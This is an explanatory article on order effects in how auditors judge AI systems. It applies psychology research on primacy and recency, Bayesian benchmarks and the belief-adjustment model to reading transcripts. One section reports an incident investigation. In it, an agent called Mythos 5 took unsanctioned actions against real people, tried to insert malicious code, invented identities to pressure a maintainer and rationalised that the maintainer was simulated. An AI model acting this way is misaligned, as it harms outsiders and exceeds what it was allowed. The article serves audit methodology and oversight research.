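# Does the order in which auditors meet an AI system's errors bias their verdict?

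## What an audit verdict is and when order should not affect it

Auditors of an AI system examine its behaviour to reach an overall judgement, the verdict. They often do this by reviewing a series of the system's outputs, some good and some bad. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a risk level, or an estimated error rate. Psychologists have long known that people can reach different judgements when they receive the same information in a different order, and this may also affect auditors.

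Suppose two auditors each examine the same 20 outputs from one model. Sixteen are fine and four are failures, such as invented citations. The first auditor sees the failures at the start of the session and fails the model, while the second sees them at the end and passes it. (With other auditors or other material, the disagreement could go the other way.) Both saw the same evidence, so if they are equally strict, the order in which they saw it caused their disagreement.

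### How people judge frontier models

Much of an auditor's work is reading transcripts. A transcript records the messages, the tool calls and, where the developer allows access, the model's written reasoning from one run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines the wider practice of log analysis as "systematic tracking and analysis of the inputs, execution, and outputs" of an AI agent during a test. Some runs produce more text than anyone reads closely. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single research task on which an agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens (fragments of words), with 79 sub-agent deployments.

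Auditors therefore sample transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, and over-sampling rare categories that matter. This is a sensible way to limit the reading, but reading only the start and end gives those turns more weight than the middle, even before any psychological bias affects the verdict.

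Auditors also probe a model directly, by asking it questions or trying to make it misbehave. One safety report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists attacks by outside testers, a live bug bounty, informal reports from pilot use and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

The third kind of work is checking AI graders, which are language models that score or sort another model's outputs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. A person at the end of such a process sees what the machines passed on. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people check a grader by labelling a sample themselves, ideally without seeing the grader's labels. They also recommend randomising the order of the sample, because position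 can affect ratings. Graders have order biases too, so using a model instead of a person does not remove the problem. Pilditch and colleagues leave the human reviewer responsible for deciding what the evidence supports.

### What people judged in one 2026 investigation

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

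AISI (2026) followed this in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model had behaved that way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During the incident, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a simulated character. The investigators repeatedly asked it whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons it gave. They compiled 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file. Such files hold instructions for an AI coding assistant, and many human programmers keep them.

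Another Claude model, Opus 5, then applied the list to each response. The investigators concluded overall, from these labels and other experiments, that Mythos 5 likely engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that how useful a conclusion is for finishing the task influences whether the model reaches it. The invalid justifications all favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. The investigators' overall conclusion rests largely on counts over many controlled runs, so reading order has less room to affect it than it would to affect one person's impression of one long transcript.

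A verdict can also be a rate or a report that auditors found no confirmed cases of a behavior. The same investigators estimated that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples across 100 simulated scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported no confirmed research sabotage in four frontier models.

### Order effects, and the judgements they act on

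An order effect is a difference in judgement that comes only from the order in which people saw the same items. An item here is one output, transcript or test case. Experiments have produced both primacy effects, in which early items weigh more, and recency effects, in which late items do. The two auditors above show primacy, since the one who saw the failures first was harsher.

A single verdict cannot reveal an order effect, because an auditor can see the same 20 outputs for the first time in only one order. Detecting an effect requires comparing groups of auditors who see the outputs in different orders, with enough people in each group for differences in strictness to average out.

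It also matters what kind of judgement the auditor has to give. An item score is a judgement of one item alone, such as "output 7 is a failure", made without revising the overall verdict. A running verdict is an overall judgement that the auditor restates after each item, and an end-of-session verdict is an overall judgement given once, after all the items. Psychologists call these two the step-by-step and end-of-sequence response modes. In AISI's investigation, labelling one response as containing an invalid justification was an item score, and "motivated reasoning" was an overall verdict.

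Order can affect the scores for individual outputs or the overall verdict. An auditor's standards may drift, so that they fail output 7 but would have passed it had it come second. Or two auditors who see the outputs in different orders may agree on all 20 item scores and still disagree about the model. These effects have different remedies, and readers cannot tell which one occurred if the audit records only the final verdict.

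### The order-free benchmark

We can call a verdict biased by order only if we know what it should have been. Probability theory gives a clear answer in one case. If the model does not change during the session and each output is an independent draw from it, the order in which errors appear should not affect the verdict.

Call the model's unknown failure rate *p*. The probability of any particular sequence with 4 failures and 16 successes is *p*⁴(1 − *p*)¹⁶. Moving the failures around only rearranges the factors in a product, so every order gives the same expression and supports the same conclusion. Now suppose the auditor starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives an estimated failure rate of

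(failures + 1) / (items + 2) = 5/22, or about 23%.

The extra 1 and 2 come from the prior, which has the same weight as seeing one failure and one success beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use this kind of model as a benchmark for how people learn about an AI system's accuracy. The relevant property, which they call path independence, is that updating one item at a time gives the same result as updating on all the items at once.

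Path independence does not mean that the running verdict stays the same along the way.

| Items seen | Estimate, failures first | Estimate, failures last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 42% | 8% |
| 16 | 28% | 6% |
| 20 | 23% | 23% |

The two auditors should disagree sharply halfway through, since they have seen different evidence, but they should agree by the end. They converge because each new item moves the estimate less than the one before. The first item moves it a third of the way towards 100% (for a failure) or 0% (for a success), and the twentieth moves it only 1/22 of the way. Moving it a tenth of the way every time would instead produce a recency effect, even though the rule looks reasonable at each step. An auditor who followed that rule, starting from 50%, would finish at about 12% with the failures first and 40% with the failures last.

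Auditors can follow the benchmark and still reasonably disagree. With only twenty items, the middle 95% of the probability for the failure rate runs from about 8% to 42%. An auditor with a more favourable starting view, equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 20 earlier outputs, would estimate 5/40, or 12.5%. Another might count one dangerous failure as ten trivial ones. These differences are not order effects, because each auditor would reach the same answer with the items in any order.

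Slow learning need not be an order effect either. The 240 participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. An auditor who treated each output as half an output would estimate 3/12, or 25%, in either order. That auditor gives the evidence too little weight, and shuffling the outputs would not change that.

The result assumes that the auditor has a single prior, but real auditors may keep several starting views open, perhaps "this is a careful model" and "this is a sloppy one". Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, analyses people who drop the views that fit the evidence badly and update the rest. An auditor who abandons "careful" for good after four early failures cannot give the next 16 good outputs their full weight. Kovach proves that this kind of updating can produce a primacy effect,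 and that the only rule in this family sure to avoid it is the one that never discards a starting view. Each step may seem sensible to the auditor, but the verdict on a fixed set of independent outputs still should not depend on their order.

### When order does carry information

The order of the items should not affect the verdict if shuffling them would lose no useful information about the model, as with 20 independent outputs. In several common situations shuffling would lose such information, and a verdict that depends on order is then not necessarily biased.

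The clearest case in which order should affect the verdict is when the developer updates the model midway through the audit. Suppose the update comes after the tenth item and the auditor wants to judge the current version. If the failures came first, the new version has produced none in 10 items, and the estimate from those items alone is 1/12, or 8%. If the failures came last, it has produced 4 in 10, and the estimate is 5/12, or 42%. Both estimates are correct. But the update justifies giving extra weight only to late items, so it would not excuse an auditor who gave extra weight to early ones. Changes to the test matter in the same way. AISI found that its staff had misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted way to succeed.

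A change of task is harder to judge. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues used one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each. Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat a full reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict as a general rule, because a system's skill at one task is often some guide to its skill at another. Still, an auditor who moves from coding items to medical ones should not pool them automatically.

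Errors can also grow within a long conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the attack in a simulation after adding 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. In 25 runs, they questioned the model after every turn. As the attack went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and its answers contained more invalid justifications. New evidence does not seem to explain the trend. In 18 of the 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that what the model had observed counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one run it judged that the observations favoured a link. The result covers one model in one scenario, and another model did the labelling. Still, an auditor who gave the late turns more weight when predicting the model's behaviour on long tasks would be responding to a real change in its answers.

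For this reason, it is usually safe to shuffle transcripts but unsafe to shuffle the turns inside them. When Dubois and colleagues built a grader to detect refusals, they had it read each transcript whole because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

Even separate transcripts can depend on one another. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI warned that its 19 cases were not separate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts by run instead, and reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Runs are a better unit, but the nine are not independent if an earlier run helped cause a later one.

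In some audits, the auditor chooses each probe based on the results of the last. Järviniemi and colleagues did some of this: they based several of the clarifications on justifications Mythos 5 had already given, sometimes removing the details it had cited. This method is good for testing whether a particular excuse actually drives the behavior, but poor for estimating an overall failure rate. If an auditor finds a weakness on the third probe and gets a failure on each of five follow-ups, a colleague who receives the eight results in shuffled order, without being told how the probes were chosen, would count six failures and estimate a rate of 7/10. The auditor who ran the session knows that five of the six failures were follow-ups to a single discovery, and can reasonably report one serious weakness but say very little about how often ordinary users would encounter it.

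## Why early information can dominate an impression

The best-known evidence for primacy effects concerns judgements of people. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) gave college students six adjectives that supposedly described one person. A group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and a group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. The experimenter read each list twice, pausing about five seconds between words. Each student then wrote a short sketch of the person and chose the better-fitting trait from each pair of opposites on a list.

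Most students described an able person with some faults when the list began with "intelligent", and someone whose faults held back his abilities when it began with "envious". Their choices between traits showed the same pattern. Asch then gave another 24 students both orders, the unfavourable one first. Fourteen said their impression had changed and ten said it had not. Some of the ten said they had waited for the whole list before deciding, so primacy isn't inevitable even in a task this simple.

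A second list gave a weaker result. It began with "intelligent", continued with five more words, most of them flattering, and ended with "evasive". Some students pushed the last word into the background or ignored it, while another said it "changed my entire idea of the person". Smith (2009), in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, points out that Asch did not run statistical tests on any of these results, and Asch conceded that short lists of traits produce only weak impressions.

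### The replication record

Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, repeated the basic comparison on a much larger scale, with 2,882 participants across five experiments. Participants heard descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious", with the most positive word either first or last. The experiments supported a small primacy effect. Listeners might reasonably give the first word extra weight because speakers often put the most important thing first. To test this explanation, Sullivan told some participants that a computer had put the words in random order. Sullivan found no evidence that guesses about the speaker explained the effect.

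FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three replications of Asch's work, two with mixed results and one failure. Only Sullivan's, which had mixed results, is about order. The failed replication tested a different claim in Asch's paper, that warmth matters more than other traits, and the other mixed result comes from a repeat of Asch's experiment on the words "warm" and "cold".

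A more serious challenge comes from a study that used behaviour instead of adjectives. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising (2020) had 1,395 people judge videos of 200 others. Each judge watched one person in ten situations, such as singing a favourite song, in random order, according to Such Science's *New study questions whether first impressions matter as much as people think*. The researchers expected a primacy effect and registered their analyses in advance, but they found none. Judgements from later situations were more closely associated with the overall impression than those from earlier ones, which the researchers attributed to judges becoming better acquainted with the person.

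This is good evidence that first impressions of real behaviour needn't dominate, but it does not settle whether order matters. Asch compared groups who received the same items in opposite orders, while this result is based on how closely each judgement tracked the final impression. A judge's rating of the tenth video may already reflect conclusions from the first nine, so it could track the final impression closely even if the first video shaped that impression most. The judges also rated people as they went along, and Smith found that rating step by step can remove primacy. The researchers' claim to have "conclusively" shown that the effect does not exist therefore seems too strong.

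By contrast, the recent paper *Matters Order* reports strong primacy in implicit evaluations in three preregistered experiments with nearly 900 participants in all. Psychologists infer implicit evaluations from people's responses on indirect tests instead of asking for an opinion. An audit verdict is a stated opinion, so Sullivan's small effect is more relevant to audits.

### Thirty problems, fifteen solved

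Five experiments that Edward Jones and four colleagues reported in 1968, which Smith describes, came much closer to an audit. Participants watched a person attempt 30 difficult multiple-choice problems. In the first experiment the person always solved 15, but one group saw most of the successes early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them at random points. The participants then rated the person's intelligence, predicted the person's score on a second series of problems, and recalled the score on the first.

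Participants who saw the successes early rated the person as more able than the other groups did. They also predicted a higher future score and recalled more correct answers than those who saw the successes late. Nykon (1983), in *Self-schemata and the Primacy Effect*, adds that they overestimated how well the person had done. An auditor who estimates a failure rate from memory could likewise get the count wrong before starting to weigh the evidence.

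Jones and colleagues had expected the opposite, that observers would give more credit to someone who improved. Their first explanation was that participants, who had attempted the same problems and received rigged feedback that they had solved 10, might have protected their self-esteem by deciding that the other person was unusually talented. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, when participants only watched. It also remained when the person was shown on videotape, which kept their expressions and manner the same in every order.

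In 1981 McAndrew ran a study without a performer. Participants marked 30 answers from a fictitious student, turned the paper over before they could count the correct ones, and estimated the score. Those who had seen more of the correct answers early gave higher estimates, thought the student more intelligent, and expected a better result on the next 30. Order affected their overall judgement even though they had marked every answer themselves. The task closely resembles labelling a model's outputs one by one and then giving an end-of-session verdict from memory.

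Other researchers soon got the reverse result. Jones and Welsh argued in 1971 that primacy is a limited effect and that recency is the rule in everyday life. They objected that the problems in the 1968 experiments gave the solver nothing to learn. They showed observers a strategy game in which one student lost ground for the first third, held steady, and then recovered to draw level, while the opponent did the opposite. Observers judged the student who recovered to be smarter. Cooper, Lowe and Baron reported another reversal in *Pattern of past performance and expected future performance* (1976).

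Observers' beliefs about ability may explain much of the conflict. Smith cites a 2000 experiment by Butler in which participants saw a pupil's mathematics scores either rise or fall. Participants who thought ability was fixed judged the pupil more able when the scores fell, while those who thought it could grow judged the pupil more able when the scores rose. Likewise, an auditor who thinks of an unchanging model as a learner may give too much weight to good results near the end of an audit.

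### Three explanations of primacy

Asch thought the first words set the direction of an impression, which changes what listeners take the later words to mean. After "intelligent", one student read stubbornness as the firmness of someone who knows what he is talking about, but after "envious", the same trait became one of the things holding a person back. In a separate experiment, Asch asked students for synonyms of the words in a list. They gave words like "helpful" and "courageous" for "strong" when it followed "kind, wise, honest, calm", and "ruthless" and "overbearing" when it followed "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm".

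If this explanation is right, order should alter how people score ambiguous items and have much less effect on items that can only be read one way. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports two experiments in which people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average at the end. Their guesses showed strong primacy, even though a seven means the same wherever it comes in the series. Estimating a failure rate also involves averaging, with a one for each failure and a zero for each success. Change of meaning may well happen with personality traits, but primacy can occur without it.

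Norman Anderson, who ran many of the follow-ups to Asch's work, preferred the simpler explanation that people pay less attention as a series goes on. If so, later items carry less weight whatever they contain, and anything that holds people's attention should remove the primacy effect. Smith describes a 1963 test by Anderson and Hubert in which primacy disappeared or gave way to recency when participants expected to have to recall all the adjectives. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *First Impressions Matter* (2016) cites two further findings that fit this explanation: people spend less time reading each new statement about a person, and they show more primacy when they are tired.

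Dennis and Ahn point out in *Primacy in causal strength judgments* that people may pay less attention as they go on for two different reasons. They may get bored or tired, or they may attend closely at the start because they are forming a hypothesis, and relax once they have one. In the second case, their attention drops because they have made up their minds.

Dennis and Ahn tested the boredom explanation. In their first experiment, 17 students read 40 short cases, each saying whether a patient had eaten a fictional plant and had shown a certain reaction. In one block of 20 cases, the plant and the reaction usually occurred together. In the other block, one usually occurred without the other. Across all 40 cases, the two were not associated. The students then rated the plant's effect from −100 (strongly prevents the reaction) to 100 (strongly causes it). The average rating was 17.05 when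 the block suggesting that the plant caused the reaction came first and −3.04 when it came second.

In a follow-up with 62 students, Dennis and Ahn offered some of them a reward for accuracy. If boredom were the cause, the reward should at least have weakened the effect. They concluded from this and their other follow-up work that fatigue was an unlikely explanation. They also cite an experiment by Chapman, who made participants type the first letter of every symptom they saw to keep their attention on each case. Order effects still appeared, though of a somewhat different kind.

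Smith's own experiments support the same conclusion. Players of ultimate frisbee watched clips of another player catching and throwing, and rated that player's ability at the end. Only those who scored high on motivation to think showed primacy, which counts against the idea that primacy comes from laziness. Making the raters accountable for their judgements did not remove the effect.

The remaining explanation is discounting. Anderson and Jacobson proposed in 1965 that people notice a late item that conflicts with their impression but treat it as unreliable. Jones and colleagues similarly suggested that once observers have judged someone's ability, they attribute later changes in performance to luck or motivation. Discounting should therefore affect only late items that conflict with the early ones, and people might still remember those items well. It should also be strongest for qualities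 that people consider stable, which fits the reversal in the strategy game.

In Hartwick's *Presentation and Chronological Order Effects in Memory and Judgments* (1981), participants read 12 episodes about a student's performance in an English literature course. Their judgements of the student's ability showed primacy only if they had been attending to ability as they read, and the effect was smaller when they made the judgement two days later. Their memory favoured early episodes whatever they had been attending to, and the delay didn't change this. Biased memory therefore can't fully explain the ability judgements. Hartwick explained them with a modified form of discounting that also depends on the focus of attention.

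Discounting of later information seems to be the best single explanation for primacy in judgements of ability, based on evidence that doesn't depend on memory. It works less well when people average numbers, because they have no obvious reason to consider a late number unreliable. Primacy probably has several causes, whose relative importance depends on the task.

### How much a small loss of weight matters

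Even a mild decline in weight can produce a large order effect. Suppose an auditor examines 10 items, 3 of them failures, and gives each item 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The first item has a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and the tenth about 0.39. The weights add up to about 6.51, and the perceived failure rate is the failures' share of that total.

| Position of the 3 failures | Total weight of the failures | Perceived failure rate |
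|---|---|---|
| First to third | 2.71 | 42% |
| Fourth to sixth | 1.98 | 30% |
| Eighth to tenth | 1.30 | 20% |

The true rate is 30% in every row. If the audit had a pass mark of 25%, the model would fail when its errors came first and pass when they came last.

Longer sessions make this worse, because the last items have even less weight. For the two auditors who saw 4 failures in 20 outputs, the same rule gives a failure rate of 39% with the failures first and 7% with the failures last, when the true rate is 20%. This rule reverses the one in which an auditor moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new item, which favours late evidence by the same factor.

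The factor of 0.9 is only an illustration. Anderson found in 1965 that an adjective's influence fell linearly with its position, and the slope for an auditor could be steeper, flatter or zero. The calculation also does not explain why the weights fall. An auditor might arrive at 20% either by skimming the last three outputs or by reading them carefully and explaining them away.

### Which explanation fits an auditor reading transcripts

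None of these experiments involved people auditing an AI model, so any application to auditors is conjecture. The kind of failure probably matters a good deal. Early items can do little to change the meaning of an invented citation, but many transcripts are less clear. Suppose an agent deletes a log file without being asked. An auditor may see this as tidying up after ten careful runs, but as an attempt to hide something after three runs in which the agent faked its test results. Change of meaning seems most likely to matter in ambiguous cases like this, and it would show up in the item scores.

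When a failure is clear, discounting is the better guess. An auditor may flag the failure in output 18, score it correctly, and still dismiss it as a fluke because the earlier outputs were reliable. Auditors usually have good reason to assume that a model's abilities stay the same during a session, but the same assumption seems to have encouraged observers in the problem-solving experiments to make up their minds early.

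Declining attention is a more plausible explanation for the influence of early errors in an audit than the laboratory tests suggest. Dennis and Ahn's students read 40 cases of two lines each, and Smith's players watched short clips. An auditor who spends a day reading long agent transcripts may miss failures by the afternoon. Those late failures would go unflagged, whereas an auditor who discounts later evidence would flag them but give them too little weight in the verdict.

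The size of any effect is also uncertain. The person in Jones's first experiment failed half the problems, while a model in an audit may fail one time in a hundred. When failures are that rare, the first one usually comes after a long run of good outputs. If auditors discount evidence that conflicts with their first impression, they would then tend to be too lenient.

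## When the first or the last evidence weighs more

Discounting and fading attention can explain why early evidence weighs more, but many experiments have found the opposite. In 1992 the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed 76 experiments on order. According to Smith, 36 found primacy, 35 found recency and five found no order effect. To explain the split, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model. It predicts the direction of an order effect from features of the task, above all whether people restate their judgement after each item or give it once at the end.

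### How the model works

The model treats a person's current belief as an anchor, a starting point that each new item pulls up or down. The rule for one step is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

where

- Sₖ is the belief after k items, from 0 to 1. For an auditor, it could be the belief that a model is fit for release.
- Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before the latest item, which serves as the anchor. S₀ is the belief before the first item.
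- xₖ is the latest item, and s(xₖ) is how favourable the person takes it to be.
- R is the reference point against which the person judges the item.
- wₖ is the adjustment weight, from 0 to 1, which sets how far the item moves the belief.

The value of R depends on the task. In an evaluation task, people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, such as "this model is fit for release". R is 0, and s(xₖ) runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). In an estimation task, people estimate an amount, such as the average severity of a model's failures. They compare each item with their current estimate, so R is Sₖ₋₁.

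The weight of a piece of evidence depends on what the person already believes. In an evaluation task, a bad item has a weight of αSₖ₋₁ and a good item has a weight of β(1 − Sₖ₋₁), where Sₖ₋₁ is the person's existing belief and α and β are their sensitivities to bad and good evidence. A bad item therefore removes a fixed share of the existing belief, and a good item closes a fixed share of the gap between that belief and 1. If α is 0.5, one clear failure lowers an auditor's belief in a model from 0.9 to 0.45, but lowers a more doubtful auditor's belief only from 0.2 to 0.1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this larger drop from a higher starting belief as a contrast or surprise effect.

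Suppose an auditor starts at 0.5, has a sensitivity of 0.5 to both kinds of evidence, and sees one clearly good output (+1) and one clearly bad one (−1).

| Order | Start | After the first output | After the second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

The auditor ends up on the side of whichever output came last, which is a recency effect. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in either order. Suppose a good output is three times as likely from a fit model as from an unfit one, and a bad output is three times as likely from an unfit model as from a fit one. Under Bayes' rule, the good output also raises the auditor's belief from 0.5 to 0.75, but the bad one then returns it to 0.5, and the opposite order also ends at 0.5. The two rules differ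 most when the auditor is nearly certain. From 0.99, the bad output lowers the belief to 0.97 under Bayes' rule and to 0.495 under the contrast rule.

The final belief should be (1 − α)[S₀ + β(1 − S₀)] when the good output comes first and (1 − α)S₀ + β[1 − (1 − α)S₀] when the bad one does. The second is higher by αβ, whatever the starting belief. An auditor who takes failures much more seriously than successes, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, would be harsher in both orders but would still finish at 0.12 when the bad output comes last and 0.28 when the good one does. If both outputs were half as strong (+0.5 and −0.5), a gap of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.06. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) likewise reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

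When all the items point the same way, their order should not affect an evaluation, such as whether a model is unsafe. Each bad item multiplies the belief that the model is safe by some fraction, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Order can affect an estimate, such as how bad the model's failures are on average. Suppose an auditor rates three failures 2, 4 and 9 for severity out of 10, takes the first rating as the initial estimate, and moves halfway towards each later one. The estimate ends at 6, or at 4.25 if the failures come in reverse, while the true average is 5.

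The auditor described earlier who moved the estimated failure rate a tenth of the way towards each new result followed this rule, with a sensitivity of 0.1 to both kinds of evidence.

### What changes when the verdict comes at the end

The steps above assume that people update after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a different process for a single judgement at the end. The first item becomes the anchor if the person has no earlier opinion. The person then averages the remaining items and adjusts the anchor once towards that average.

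Smith works through an example with eight performances, which score 8, 8, 8, 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 out of 10. With an adjustment weight of 0.5, the overall judgement is 6.29 when the good performances come first and 3.71 when the poor ones do, although the average score is 5 in both cases. This primacy effect comes entirely from the first item, which has half of the total weight, while the other seven have about 7% each.

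This end-of-session process strains memory, because the person has to hold every item after the first in mind. Hogarth and Einhorn argued that when items are complex, people update as they go instead, even if nobody asks for a judgement until the end. This should produce recency in both response modes. They also argued that a long series pushes judgements towards primacy, because each new item is a smaller share of everything the person has seen, and because people tire.

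The table shows these predictions for mixed evidence next to the count, as reproduced in Smith, from the 76 experiments. A short series had 2 to 12 items, and a long one had at least 17.

| Series | Items | Verdict | Prediction | Found primacy | Found recency | Found no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | End-of-session | Primacy | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Short | Simple | Running | Recency | 0 | 16 | 0 |
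| Short | Complex | End-of-session | Recency | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Short | Complex | Running | Recency | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Long | Simple | End-of-session | Towards primacy | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Long | Simple | Running | Towards primacy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | Complex | End-of-session | Towards primacy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | Complex | Running | Towards primacy | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 54 experiments with a single final judgement, 34 found primacy, and 20 of the 22 with repeated judgements found recency. The model fits these results well, but Hogarth and Einhorn knew the results when they built it, so the fit isn't an independent test. Their later experiments, with scenarios such as a baseball player whose form improved after coaching, found recency for mixed evidence whether people gave a single final judgement or repeated ones.

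An auditor who reads dozens of agent transcripts works through a long series of complex items. Only six of the 76 experiments used such a series, and their results were too evenly split to be of much use. The two with running verdicts even went against the predicted tendency towards primacy.

### Running verdicts and recency

Financial auditors are probably the closest professional comparison. They also weigh a series of mixed evidence, to judge whether a claim in a company's accounts holds up. In 1988 Ashton and Ashton gave accountants and auditing students four pieces of evidence and had them revise their judgement as they went. Later pieces weighed more when the evidence was mixed (a recency effect), but order had no effect when all the evidence pointed one way.

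Those cases were simplified, so Tubbs, Messier and Knechel repeated the test with more detailed scenarios in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors (*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, 1990). Order made no difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative, as the multiplication rule implies. In the two experiments with mixed evidence, auditors who revised their judgement step by step gave more weight to later evidence both times, while those who gave one judgement at the end did so in only one.

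Tubbs and colleagues concluded that the results support the model. That seems right for the step-by-step auditors, but the final judgements fit less well, because the model predicts primacy for simple items and recency for complex ones, and one of these experiments found neither. Each scenario also had only two or four pieces of evidence, so the auditors had little to forget.

Experiments with mock jurors have found something similar. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado recruited 159 people online to read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence in a case loosely based on a real one. In one condition, participants gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each piece. Their final probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and they also gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution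 came last.

The other participants read each side's evidence as a block, and their final judgements showed no reliable order effect. Qiao and Lagnado call this the end-of-sequence condition, but these participants gave a judgement after each block, not only at the end. The result therefore suggests that restating a verdict does not produce recency by itself. The number of restatements, or the amount of evidence people judge each time, may matter.

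In a follow-up, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block. Their average probability of guilt was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence came last. Qiao and Lagnado treat this difference as no effect and conclude that recency depends on judging the late evidence piece by piece. That may be right, but the sample was too small to show it, since the figures are compatible with a recency effect of up to about 15 percentage points.

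At each step, Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They used the answers to calculate what Bayes' rule would give from each person's previous judgement. The piece-by-piece judgements stayed close to these calculations at every stage, which is puzzling because Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever the order of the evidence.

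The puzzle has two likely explanations. Small errors may have built up because each calculation started from the person's latest judgement. Or participants may have judged the same piece of evidence stronger or weaker depending on what they had already read. If the second happened in an AI audit, order would have changed the item scores as well as the verdict, so the audit team could not correct the verdict by adding up the item scores.

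### The frisbee experiment

In sport, by contrast, step-by-step judgement seems to have removed a primacy effect. Smith showed 240 club ultimate frisbee players eight clips of one player catching and throwing: three good, two moderate and three poor. Half saw the good clips first, and the others saw the poor ones first. All the participants had already rated another player, whose clips were the same for everyone, so Smith could correct for generous and harsh raters.

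Each of the four conditions had 60 people. The table shows how much higher participants rated the player's ability, on a ten-point scale, when the good clips came first.

| When participants rated the player | Advantage from good clips first |
|---|---|
| Once, after all the clips | 0.76 |
| Once, after all the clips, with 12-second pauses between clips | 0.69 |
| One overall rating after each clip, then a full set at the end | 1.13 |
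| A full set of five ratings after each clip | 0.01 |

Step-by-step judgement removed primacy only in the last condition, where participants filled in the full set of ratings after each clip, although it is commonly said to remove primacy in general. When participants gave one overall rating after each clip, the primacy effect remained and was, if anything, larger. Greenlees and colleagues had found the same in 2007 with clips of a soccer player. Coaches, players and non-players all showed primacy, whether they rated him after each clip or only at the end. The pauses in Smith's experiment lasted about as long as filling in the full set of ratings, so extra time alone doesn't seem to explain why the full set removed primacy.

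In the full-ratings condition, participants behaved much as they should. After one clip, their average rating was 5.6 if the clip was good and 3.8 if it was poor. By the end, the two groups' averages were close, at 4.8 and 5.2 respectively.

There are reasons for caution, though. The thesis reports that the order effect differed significantly across the four conditions, but the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Smith also collected the data for the single-rating condition about a year after the rest. And order reliably affected only a combined measure of general ability, disc control and speed of thought, not ratings of athleticism or attitude. So if an auditor gives separate verdicts on, say, a model's honesty and its competence, order may not affect both equally.

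### What "step by step" asked people to do

The step-by-step participants updated an overall verdict at each step rather than scoring each item, so these experiments don't show whether auditors should score each output during an audit.

Smith's participants rated "his overall level of ability" after each clip, not the clip itself. Qiao and Lagnado's participants restated the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence. They also rated the evidence, which is closer to item scoring, but they always gave a running verdict as well. Tubbs and colleagues were testing how auditors revise a belief about an audit claim, so their step-by-step condition almost certainly involved a running verdict too.

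There is much less evidence on item scores alone. The best comes from McAndrew's marking study, described earlier, in which scoring every answer did not prevent primacy in the overall judgement.

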